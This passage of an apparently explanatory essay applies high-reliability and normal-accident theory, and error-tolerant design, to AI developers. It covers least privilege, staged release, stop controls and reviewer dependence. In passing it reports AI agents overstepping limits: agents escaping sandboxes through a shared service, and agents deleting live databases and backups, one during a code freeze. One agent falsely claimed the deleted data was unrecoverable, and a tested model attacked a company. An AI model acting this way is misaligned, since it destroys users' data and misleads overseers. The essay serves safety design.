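Dietterich wants developers to design AI that can take part in the five processes. It should look for anomalies and near misses in its behaviour and surroundings, and it should combine different models so that one model's error does not decide the outcome. Staff should be able to predict what it will do and improvise with it when plans fail. It should also recognise when a problem is beyond its expertise and pass it to the right person.

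So far these are only research goals. A second model is also a weaker safeguard if both models can make the same mistake, as Mythos 5 and Anthropic's monitor did about the simulation.

Dietterich says that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition, which South Wales Police used at 15 public events. The police caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich calls this a false alarm rate of 91.3%, which is the share of alarms that were false, not the chance that an innocent passer-by would set one off.

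Dietterich thinks the police could still use such a system reliably. Officers could check every alarm before acting, look for patterns in the errors and keep the list of warrants up to date. He says he does not know what procedures the force actually followed, so he is describing what an organisation could do.

Dietterich then considers a proposal to put face recognition into police body cameras. An officer who is alone with a person she believes to be armed has no time to check a match, and a false one could make her more likely to shoot. He finds it difficult to imagine any organisation that could solve this problem. The software might be equally accurate at a public event, but there a second person would have time to check the match.

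The same comparison is useful for AI agents. If an agent proposes a change and waits, a careful organisation has a chance to catch its error. PocketOS lost its database and backups in about nine seconds, so even attentive staff could have prevented the loss only by limiting the agent's access beforehand. However, Dietterich does not say how to measure whether an organisation is reliable enough. Without such a measure, a company eager to deploy a system can decide for itself that it qualifies.

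Finally, he proposes that AI should monitor the people too. It would look for signs of overconfidence, complacency, reduced attention and even hubris, and it could halt operations, as any human member of a high-reliability organisation can. A modest version seems feasible, in which software reports that a reviewer has been dismissing alerts within two seconds, or that nobody has opened a log for a week. Detecting hubris would be far less reliable. If employees knew that a system was judging their attitudes from their messages, they might stop writing about their mistakes and doubts, and the organisation would lose the reports it needs to learn from small failures.

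The power to halt operations is riskier in some settings than in others. A company loses some time and computing power if a monitor wrongly stops an AI evaluation, but a warship's crew could die if a monitor wrongly shuts down the ship's defences during an attack.

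## Does high-reliability practice work, and could AI companies adopt it?

The Berkeley researchers were partly answering Charles Perrow, who thought some technologies would produce disasters however well people ran them. If he was right, an AI company could copy every practice of an aircraft carrier's crew and still have a catastrophe. Even if he was wrong, those practices may not have caused the carriers' good safety records, or may not work in a business that changes its technology every few months.

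### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *Book Review*, a summary of his argument, describes four separate failures whose interaction was catastrophic. Perrow concluded that such accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads rapidly to the rest.

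In a complex system, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before operators can work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident, or system accident. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that these two properties do not cause an accident unless something also goes wrong, though that initial failure can be small.

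Extra safeguards can make matters worse, because each is another part that can interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. It blocked the coolant flow, and part of the core melted. Tests of a new safety system also helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl, according to Princeton University Press's description of Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*.

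The shared service through which OpenAI's agents escaped may be another case. Such a service lets a sandbox obtain software without an open internet connection, but OpenAI's also linked agents working on separate tasks, which nobody had planned. People still had time to intervene. PocketOS's database was lost too quickly for that, which is an example of tight coupling, but the cause was a single access key rather than an obscure combination of failures.

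Perrow also doubted that any organisation could be well suited to running a complex, tightly coupled system. He argued that complexity requires local control, because the people closest to a fault can respond to what they see, while tight coupling requires central control, because one team's action immediately changes what the others have to deal with. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes high-reliability researchers' reply that an organisation can leave decisions to people on the spot if a shared culture has given them all the same goals.

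Engineers have criticised how Perrow applied his normal accident theory. He classified whole industries by complexity and coupling, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) find in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that his classification predicts accidents badly. Commercial aircraft are in his most dangerous category but rarely crash. Manufacturing is in the least dangerous, although many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from its accident rate, which would make the argument circular. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, counts the theory among the field's widely cited but problematic ones.

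Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents, but not that they make accidents inevitable. They argue that designers decide how complex and tightly coupled a system is, and can often remove a hazard instead of adding a safeguard against it. In Perrow's defence, Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues say many readers wrongly think he was interested only in technology, when he also wrote about organisations.

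### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a hard case for Perrow, because if any organisation could prevent an accident, it should be a disciplined military one with every reason to avoid it. According to Princeton University Press, Sagan's research in formerly classified archives uncovered a history of "close calls", which he used to challenge the optimists.

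Leveson and colleagues observe that each of the same close calls may instead show that the defences worked, since nobody had set off a nuclear weapon by accident in more than 60 years.

The absence of accidental detonations can't settle whether high-reliability practice works. If the chance of one were 1% a year, there would be about a 55% chance of going 60 years without any. At 5% a year, the chance would still be about one in twenty. An organisation could therefore run an unacceptable risk for decades without having an accident.

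To choose between the two readings, an investigator would have to find out what stopped each incident. The defences were robust if a safeguard stopped it as planned and several others remained in reserve, whereas a chance discovery would mean people were lucky. In Anthropic's tests, one model stopped attacking a company after concluding that the company was real. No barrier in the environment made it stop, so this is poor evidence that the environment was safe.

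### Which organisations count as highly reliable?

Karlene Roberts proposed identifying high-reliability organisations by how many times they could have had a catastrophe but didn't. An organisation qualifies if the number is in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation would pass. Suppose a firm carries out a million dangerous operations a year and 100 end in disaster. It would qualify because it avoided disaster 999,900 times, even though it has one about every four days. Dulac and colleagues would compare accident rates instead. They add that the rate for carrier landings is higher than for many other hazardous activities, although they give no figure.

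Supporters of the theory can also explain away a failure by saying the organisation had stopped being highly reliable, as the anaesthesia newsletter did with the submarine Greeneville. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a more careful attempt, by Shrivastava and colleagues, to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organisations change. At first people follow good procedures and have few accidents. Over time they find more efficient ways to work and drift away from the procedures. This may do little harm until an emergency or a special mission requires close coordination between teams that are no longer prepared for it, and a normal accident can follow. This is plausible, but managers would still need a way to tell how far their own organisation had drifted.

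### What the founding studies can show

The Berkeley researchers had no comparison group of organisations with bad safety records. If nine out of ten safe plants hold a daily safety meeting, that means little unless a smaller share of dangerous plants do. Several thousand papers now deal with high-reliability organisations, but Johnston's *What do we really know about HROs* says much is still unresolved.

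Industries have adopted the conclusion anyway. Seligmann describes an official review of fatal accidents in Queensland's mines and quarries from 2000 to 2019, which recommended that mining companies try to become high-reliability organisations. As he reconstructs it, the reasoning was that organisations with excellent records had certain characteristics, which researchers believed caused those records, so mines should acquire them too.

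Leveson and colleagues think the organisations in the founding studies had unusual advantages. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. These systems were loosely coupled, so their good records did not refute Perrow's argument about tightly coupled systems. Their technology also changed slowly, and safety was nearly the purpose of the work.

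Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA managers told staff that safety came first, even as shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Dulac and colleagues say the organisations had perfect technical knowledge, but La Porte and Consolini, whom they quote, wrote of "nearly full knowledge" and of staff who feared becoming complacent. Dulac and colleagues also omit the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant from their list of cases, although its staff did have to weigh safety against revenue.

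The two sides also agree more than their debate suggests. In a passage that Williams and Yampolskiy quote, La Porte valued Perrow's analysis as a corrective for decision-makers with unrealistic assumptions about their systems. Dulac and colleagues think other organisations should copy many aspects of the carriers' safety culture.

### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson and colleagues' most important objection is that reliability is not the same as safety. In engineering, a part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can run reliably for years while poisoning its neighbours. OpenAI's repair in early July likewise made a service reliable again without making the tests safe.

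An accident can happen even when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander's legs normally produced spurious signals as they unfolded. Its software was designed to treat such signals as proof that the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines too early. The craft crashed because the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact. Similarly, in the Amazon outage, the engineer's access and the agent's use of it both worked normally, but together they bypassed the sign-off rule.

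High-reliability researchers recommend redundancy, such as backup equipment or a second person who repeats a check. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a commentary on the debate, lists multiple independent channels for communication and decisions among the recommended features. Independence matters because the same mistake can defeat every backup. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Two reviewers who rely on the same wrong description of a sandbox will likewise miss the same fault.

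Leveson and colleagues also explain why a carrier can safely let its most junior sailor stop a landing. The sailor can only move the system towards a safe state, and a carrier usually operates where there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can avoid one danger but come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

Before an AI company lets any employee stop work, it should check that stopping would leave the system in a safe state. Cancelling an evaluation usually does no harm, but withdrawing an agent's access halfway through a database repair may leave the database in a worse condition than before. Switching off a model may also disrupt customers who depend on it.

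### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals offer a better test than the founding studies because many have deliberately introduced high-reliability practices. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), the health care literature cites high-reliability theory more often than Perrow's. However, PSNet's guide to high reliability acknowledges that few studies report how the practices affect patient safety.

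PSNet summarises three encouraging results. A regional health system in Canada reported fewer falls, pressure injuries and infections a year after introducing a five-point strategy. A hospital that treats many patients regardless of their ability to pay reported fewer infections after changes to its leadership, safety culture and processes. Another study found fewer medication errors and falls where organisations encouraged nurses and other front-line staff to recommend changes.

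These results are weak evidence that the practices work. PSNet gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers cannot tell whether the improvements were large. The first two results compare an organisation with its own past, and chance can distort such comparisons. Suppose a hospital has 20 infections in an average year and starts a programme after a bad year with 28. It will probably have fewer the next year even if the programme does nothing. Hospitals whose programmes fail also have less reason to publish their results.

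The third result is an association. Nurses on a well-staffed ward may have more time both to suggest improvements and to check doses. If the researchers counted errors that staff reported, the count would also depend on how willing people were to report them.

A more convincing trial would introduce the practices on different wards in random order, with assessors who did not know which wards had started. PSNet describes no such trial. Even a good result would mainly concern falls, infections and medication errors, which are common enough to count. It would be only indirect evidence about the rare disasters that aircraft carriers and nuclear plants try to prevent.

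AI developers could run such experiments more easily than hospitals could. A company that builds hundreds of test environments could randomly choose half of them for an independent check. It could then inspect all of them closely and compare how many faults remained in each half, to learn whether the check worked without waiting for an accident.

### Do AI companies have the right conditions?

The organisations in the founding studies differed among themselves, and so do AI companies, but the main contrasts are clear.

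| Condition | Founding studies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Changed slowly, often over decades | Changes within months |
| Hazards | Staff knew most of them | Staff discover new ones as models improve |
| Feedback | Usually fast, as with a bad landing | Sometimes months late |
| Training | Repeated practice at stable tasks | Tasks change along with the models |
| Outside control | Military command or government regulators | Largely the companies' own rules |
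| Delay | Acceptable on a peacetime carrier, expensive at a nuclear plant | Can cost a company its lead over competitors |

The space shuttle is a closer parallel to a new AI model than an aircraft carrier is. According to Dulac and colleagues, foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades without engineers fully understanding why. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed the shuttle to fly with potential problems not completely resolved. AI developers are arguably worse off, because they cannot predict everything a model might do from its design. Williams and Yampolskiy expect more normal accidents as AI takes on a broader role and makes systems harder to understand.

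A company doesn't need to understand a model completely to avoid most of the errors that developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. An open network connection, an access key with too many permissions and old instructions that come back into use are familiar hazards in computing, and developers could have looked for them with ordinary methods. High-reliability practice is much less help with a danger nobody has thought of, such as a harmful behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only in rare circumstances.

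The lack of long experience may also matter less than it seems. The carriers' crews were young and constantly changing, but they still performed well. They practised the same operations repeatedly and found out immediately when they made a mistake. Even if an AI company hired people with long careers in safety, much of their experience might no longer apply to its latest model.

Competition discourages caution, because a company that delays a release bears the loss while its rivals carry on. Commercial pressure also affects contractors. Dulac and colleagues quote an analysis of NASA which found that people are reluctant to bring bad news when their employer could lose an important customer. Irregular, which depends on a few large AI developers, could face the same pressure, although nothing published shows that it held back a warning. Removing competition would not be enough on its own to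 prevent accidents, since Chernobyl was a state-run plant with no commercial rivals.

Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars may be better models for AI developers. Like AI developers, they build something new each time and lose a great deal if they miss a serious fault. Many have a separate verification team whose main job is to find faults before release. A self-driving car company can also start in one district in good weather and expand only when the results justify it. This approach still needs good management, as Uber's fatal crash in Tempe showed.

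### When borrowed procedures decay

Some people who follow AI safety expect most imported procedures to fail. Checklists work well in aviation because pilots repeat well-understood tasks, while much AI research involves doing something for the first time. People tend to skip a procedure that is burdensome or doesn't fit the work, and soon managers are relying on a rule that nobody follows. The borrowed procedure would then have caused the normalisation of deviance it was meant to prevent.

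Suppose an AI company requires a second engineer to spend 15 minutes checking every change to a training environment. With 200 changes a week, the checks take 50 hours, more than one person's working week. If managers assign nobody to do this work, engineers will probably start approving changes without checking them. The records would then show that two people approved every change, which is worse than a missing second approval because it discourages anyone from checking further.

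Laboratory staff may start to ignore important safety rules if other rules seem to exist only to protect the institution from blame. An AI company can reduce this risk by dropping rules that serve no purpose and explaining what each remaining rule prevents. It should also measure whether people follow the rules, for instance by planting a few faulty changes for the reviewing engineer to catch.

This objection applies less to habits that don't prescribe the work in detail. People can report a near miss or question a reassuring explanation whether the task is routine or new. These habits still need protection from managers who want good news, but they don't become obsolete when the company trains a new model.

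### What AI companies could adopt now

An AI company could adopt several practices with only hours or days of staff time. It could investigate every case in which an agent reached something it shouldn't have, test a sandbox's isolation directly instead of trusting its description, hold a surprise drill a few times a year, and let any employee cancel an evaluation. None of these measures requires anyone to predict what a new model will do. Their benefits are unproven, but the case for trying them is strong because they take little time and a single escape can be very damaging.

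An independent inspection group would cost more. To match the proportion of staff at Diablo Canyon, an AI company with 2,000 technical employees would need over 200 people in the group. A large developer could probably afford the salaries, but it would have to take skilled people away from building models. It would also have to let the group delay a launch, or the group would have little effect on the most important decisions.

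Other practices depend on conditions that AI companies lack, such as having few enough operations for people to watch each one. Diablo Canyon could rely on thousands of written procedures because its reactors stayed much the same from year to year. Deferring to the person with the most expertise works only if somebody understands the problem, and perhaps nobody understands a new kind of model behaviour. A company can partly create the missing conditions by changing its systems less often, but then has to accept slower progress.

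Tolerance of long delays is the hardest condition for a company to create alone. A company can easily let an engineer hold up a release for a day, but if it waits six months while staff investigate a poorly understood danger, it could lose its customers, and competitors might release a similar system in the meantime. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of this disadvantage, provided someone outside the companies could enforce it.

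## How can a system be designed so that a mistake does little harm?

High-reliability practice depends on people noticing problems and acting on them. Error-tolerant design should limit the harm even when they don't, by making errors harder to commit, easier to notice and easier to undo. An AI company can do much of this without waiting for its competitors or a regulator.

### Norman's rules

In 1983 the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* that designers could reduce the number of errors and their effects by studying the kinds of errors people make. He concentrated on slips, and O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* lists his remedies for each kind.

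In a mode error, someone gives a command that would be right if the system were in a different state. For instance, an engineer deletes a table from the live database because she thinks she is connected to the copy. Norman's remedy was feedback that makes the state obvious. In a description error, someone acts on the wrong one of two similar things, so designers should make them look different. In a capture error, a familiar routine takes over from a less familiar one that begins the same way. An engineer who types the same six commands every day to release a test model may type all six on the day she meant to stop after four. Dangerous sequences should therefore not begin like routine ones. People who forget a step need a reminder. Norman's last rule was that people will make errors anyway, so designers should make the system insensitive to them.

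Norman illustrated the last rule in a later essay with the loss of the Soviet spacecraft Phobos 1 in 1988. A ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The error triggered a test sequence meant only for ground checks, and the craft began to tumble and never recovered. The magazine *Science* called this "malignant bad luck". Norman asked why it was not bad design. He argued that if radio noise had corrupted the message, people would have blamed the designers for leaving out an error-detecting code, which lets a receiver recognise a damaged message. He considered human error at least as predictable as noise.

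The comparison works better for slips than for mistakes. A code can reveal a missing letter, but it can't detect the error when a controller with a false belief about the spacecraft correctly types the wrong command. To guard against mistakes, a system has to limit what a correctly entered command can do.

### Forcing functions and safe defaults

A forcing function prevents someone from continuing until some condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. Software that starts a cybersecurity test could first try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox, and load the model only if the attempt fails. This check can catch an open sandbox even when the engineer believes it is closed, whereas a box she ticks to confirm that it is closed would not.

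Such a check covers only the routes it tries. OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared internal service, so a failed attempt to open an outside website would have given false reassurance. The check should also try every service the sandbox is allowed to use.

A safe default is a harmless setting that applies when nobody has made a decision. Norman mentions a computer operator whom Exxon fired for erasing copies of thousands of documents, some possibly related to the company's oil spill in Alaska. The operator said that none of the tapes were labelled "Do Not Destroy". Norman thought the published account had too little detail to judge the case, but argued that a well-designed system would not rely on such a label. A safer system would keep every tape unless someone had marked it for deletion.

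In an AI company, a new test environment could start without internet access, and a new agent could start with permission only to read data. Staff could grant more access for one run when they need it, after which the setting would revert. If someone forgot to change the setting, the test would fail and she would notice, whereas she might not notice a connection left open by mistake.

### Least privilege

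Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that a task requires. The retailer's agent from the earlier example needs to read customer records and mark likely duplicates, but not to delete them. If it must delete records, a limit of 50 a day would give staff time to notice an error before it deleted thousands. The agent should also have its own account, so that it cannot inherit an engineer's wider access, as an agent did at Amazon.

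Teams often find it hard to predict which permissions an agent will need. If they grant too few, the agent repeatedly stops to ask for more, and a busy engineer may eventually grant everything. To avoid this, a team could run the task on a copy of the data, record which permissions the agent uses, remove any that the task does not require, and grant only the rest for the real job.

Good feedback also helps limit the harm from a mistake. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the trouble with automation was inadequate feedback rather than automation itself. An agent's display could show how many records it has changed next to the number the engineer expected. If she expected about 40 and sees 900, she can tell that something is wrong without understanding the agent's code.

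### The Replit case

In July 2025, the founder Jason Lemkin was building an application by giving a Replit agent instructions in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent deleted live data from his database, including records of more than 1,200 company executives. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

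Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases and working on a staging environment, where users could try changes before they took effect. He also promised a simpler way to restore a project from backup and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code.

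Unlike the code freeze, separate databases do not rely on the agent following instructions. If the agent has no password for the live database, the same deletion would destroy only test data. The planning mode removes the risk while the user is still deciding what to do.

Separation has to protect live systems from test material and real data from exposure during tests. Phobos 1 failed because a test routine remained on board during the mission, and Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real website. An agent that leaks a copy of a live database harms customers' privacy as much as one that leaks the original, because the copy contains their real details. Staff can reduce this risk by filling the test database with invented records, although these may lack the irregularities that cause failures in real ones.

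### What can be undone

Lemkin's data survived because Replit had kept an earlier version. But if he had believed the agent when it said the data was lost, he might have given up on recovering it. A restore function therefore needs to show users clearly what it can recover, without relying on the agent that made the error for that information.

A system can make deletion reversible by hiding a record for 30 days before erasing it. Backups should be stored where the agent cannot reach them, since PocketOS lost its backups together with its database. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, which allowed Anthropic to discard three days of training on Mythos Preview and continue from an earlier copy.

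Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a message once the recipient has read it, or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) once others have downloaded them. If a company holds an agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them, an operator can still cancel them. The only protection for weights is to be careful before releasing them. A company with limited time for human review would do best to spend it on irreversible actions and let agents make reversible changes more freely.

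### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, compares it with the old one and expands gradually if nothing goes wrong. With automatic rollback, software returns everyone to the old version when a measurement, such as the rate of errors or complaints, crosses a limit staff set beforehand. This can happen at any hour, without anyone having to notice the problem or argue for a reversal.

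Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, and a new system prompt produces a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000. A full release would cause about 100 dangerous answers a day. A staged release that starts with 1% of conversations would cause about one a day, with a 95% chance of at least one within three days. The staged release limits the harm even before anyone notices it, but it leads to a rollback only if the monitoring recognises the answer as dangerous.

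The old version kept for rollback must include everything that affects the model's behaviour. Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 came from a change to separate code while the language model stayed the same, so restoring an earlier model would not have stopped them.

A change can pass through such a process and still fail months later, as an outage at Microsoft on 12 November 2026 showed. In July, the company had begun installing a fix for its gateways, the servers through which users reach Microsoft 365. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the executive vice-president responsible, as saying that the update went through "safe deployment" over several weeks, then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

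The fix contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under certain heavy loads. Newer machines with more processor cores were more vulnerable, but Microsoft's load tests had focused on less powerful ones. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, to the gateways that also handled email. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. Lamanna said that the missing capacity would not have had an impact on its own.

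When US traffic peaked, servers began to fail, and the servers that took over their traffic failed too. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, and a safeguard that should have contained the failure did not work.

Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a defect that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), staff took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and put it back. Some returning servers failed again under the waiting traffic. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

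A staged release tests a change only under the conditions that exist during the stages. In 2025, for example, one of Anthropic's bugs affected few requests until the company made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. Developers could compare the old and new versions again when traffic, hardware or a model's tools change. They could also practise returning to a version from three months ago, which is harder than undoing yesterday's change because other software may have come to depend on the newer version.

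Microsoft now plans to divide its gateway capacity into separate parts and make its failure zones smaller, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). This would limit the damage from undiscovered defects without requiring better predictions of which change will fail.

### A stop control that works

The day after Microsoft's outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide because the network its air traffic controllers use had become unstable. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, saw no evidence of AI-related issues.

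Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the cause was a router installation in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had tried to install the router on 21 October, but failed and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the fibre-optic line that prevented the router from configuring itself properly. "He ultimately forced it through," Bedford said, as quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Signals then flooded the network through a backup copper line.

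If Bedford is right, the technician mistakenly carried on with a plan that did not fit the condition of the line. A forcing function could have kept the router off the network until the line passed a test. But L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says years of testing had not revealed, so the technician's part in the failure remains uncertain. On 2 December the Transportation Secretary asked for an independent investigation into how the company manages the network, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

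The FAA's backup communications were not independent because they ran on the same network, as Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work*. The flood of signals affected 17 of 22 regional control centres, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. L3Harris blocked traffic from the two suspected sites, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

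The ground stop itself worked. Aircraft on the ground were safe where they were, and some radio and radar still functioned, so controllers could guide the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air to a landing. The stop was also disruptive. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, although not all resulted from the stop.

A stop control for AI agents should likewise not depend on the agent that has failed. An operator who types "stop" relies on the agent to read the message and obey it. It is safer to withdraw the agent's credentials and cut its network connection from a separate system that the agent cannot change. The control also has to stop any other agents that the agent has started and any tasks waiting to run. Otherwise the work may resume by itself, or a backlog may overwhelm the service on restart, as it did at Microsoft.

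The software should carry out each change completely or not at all, so that a stop halfway through a database repair does no damage. The stop control should also cover agents that respond to incidents. Hochstein imagines engineers struggling against agents that keep attempting repairs that don't work. If the control exempts these agents because they are meant to help, the engineers could be unable to stop them. A company should regularly test the control on running agents and measure how long it takes, since a control that has gone unused for a year may no longer be connected to everything it should stop.

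### Why two checks are seldom twice as good as one

A second person can catch the first person's errors, but two people often go wrong for the same reason, so more errors get through than if their mistakes were independent. If they were independent, an author who makes an error in one of every 100 changes and a reviewer who misses one error in 100 would let through only one faulty change in 10,000.

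Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a standard way to allow for dependence between two human actions. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, divided it into five levels, from zero to complete. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the formulas from the handbook's final edition, published in 1983. In the table, N is the chance that a person errs when nothing connects the two actions, and the examples use N = 0.01 for both people.

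| Dependence | Chance that the second errs if the first has | Result for N = 0.01 | Chance that both err | Errors that remain in 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | about 0.06 | about 0.0006 | about 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | about 0.15 | about 0.0015 | about 15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | about 0.5 | about 0.005 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

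The formula for low dependence treats the second person as certain to repeat the error in one case out of 20 and as independent in the other 19. The share of certain repeats rises to one in seven for moderate dependence and one in two for high dependence. Even low dependence leaves about six times as many errors as full independence.

A more skilled reviewer helps little. If dependence is moderate and the company replaces the reviewer with one who errs once in 1,000 cases, about 14 errors remain instead of 15, because nearly all of them come from cases in which the reviewer repeats the author's error. Adding a third person can also help less than reducing dependence. If dependence is high and the third person relies on the second as heavily as the second relies on the author, about 25 errors remain, compared with six for a single reviewer with low dependence.

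These numbers illustrate the problem but do not predict actual error rates. Yang and Park report that the handbook's weights had no documented basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for over 40 years, although the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights using student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. In eight example pairs of consecutive actions, the estimated dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, compared with 5% for the handbook's low level and 50% for its high level.

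These estimates are also rough, because each rests on one or two cases in which both actions failed, out of 12 to 16 trials. All eight pairs included at least one such case, so pairs with little dependence may be missing. The same student carried out both actions, which is not the same as one person checking another.

Suppose an engineer wrongly believes an agent will work on a copy of a database and says so in the summary of her change. A reviewer who reads only the summary will see a harmless plan and approve it. For this error, the review depends almost entirely on the engineer's belief, however careful the reviewer is. It depends on that belief much less if the reviewer checks which database the agent's password opens before reading the summary. The same reviewer could still be likely to share a different error with the engineer, such as a misunderstanding of the customer's request that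 both took from the same meeting.

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the author poses a similar problem. If the author made an error by chance, a second run of the model may well catch it. But if the model learned something false in training about how a database command works, the reviewer will probably make the same mistake as the author. The reviewer is even less independent if it reads the author's reasoning, as Anthropic's monitor did when it reviewed Mythos 5's actions.

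A reviewing model from another developer may be more independent of the model that wrote the code, although it could have learned the same error from similar training text. Running the code and examining what it changed gives a reviewer evidence that did not come from the model that wrote it.

A company can measure the dependence between an AI reviewer and the author model with a formula that Yang and Park derive. The formula subtracts the reviewer's ordinary miss rate from its miss rate on the author's errors, then divides the result by one minus the ordinary rate. If the reviewer misses 10% of errors that people planted but 40% of those the author model made, the dependence is 0.3 divided by 0.9, or about 33%. The author's errors may simply be harder to spot, so the company should also give both sets to an unrelated reviewer. If that reviewer finds them equally difficult, the 33% probably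 reflects shared weaknesses.

### Checks in hospitals

Hospitals have tried built-in checks on a large scale. In a bar-code system, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer warns the nurse if they do not match the prescription. *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010) reports a study in which observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses in a Boston hospital. Errors unrelated to timing occurred in 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it. Errors that could have harmed a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6% of doses.

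This is a substantial improvement, although Poon and colleagues measured potential rather than actual harm, and at only one hospital. The dependence formulas would also predict an improvement, since the scanner reads the wristband and the package and does not rely on the nurse's belief about which patient is in the bed.

Nurses can restore that reliance by working around the system. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) found 15 kinds of workaround in the hospitals they studied. Staff overrode the system's warnings for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded. Some nurses scanned spare copies of patients' bar codes attached to doorframes or carts. Their reasons included damaged wristbands, flat batteries and medicines without a bar code. Scanning a copy on a doorframe produces the same record as scanning the wristband, so a manager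 who looks only at the records can't tell that the nurse bypassed the check.

Surgical checklists have a more mixed record. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams used it to confirm aloud, for example, the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of serious complications from 11% to 7%.

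Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found that checklists had no clear effect on deaths or complications in 101 hospitals. They compared more than 100,000 operations before the checklists with a similar number afterwards. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the adjusted complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a fifth in the odds to a slight increase.

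Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, so other changes could have affected both results. The eight hospitals began with a higher death rate than Ontario's, which left more room for improvement, and they introduced the checklist as part of a research project with training and observers. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. A team can tick every item without thinking about any of them, and public reporting gives it a reason to do so.

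The bar-code study is the more encouraging precedent for AI developers because their software can also check an action against an independent source. A checklist before a model release could still help if each item requires evidence, such as a test showing that an attempt to leave the sandbox failed. If the items require only a signature, the Ontario result suggests that the checklist would help little.

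### What the safeguards cost

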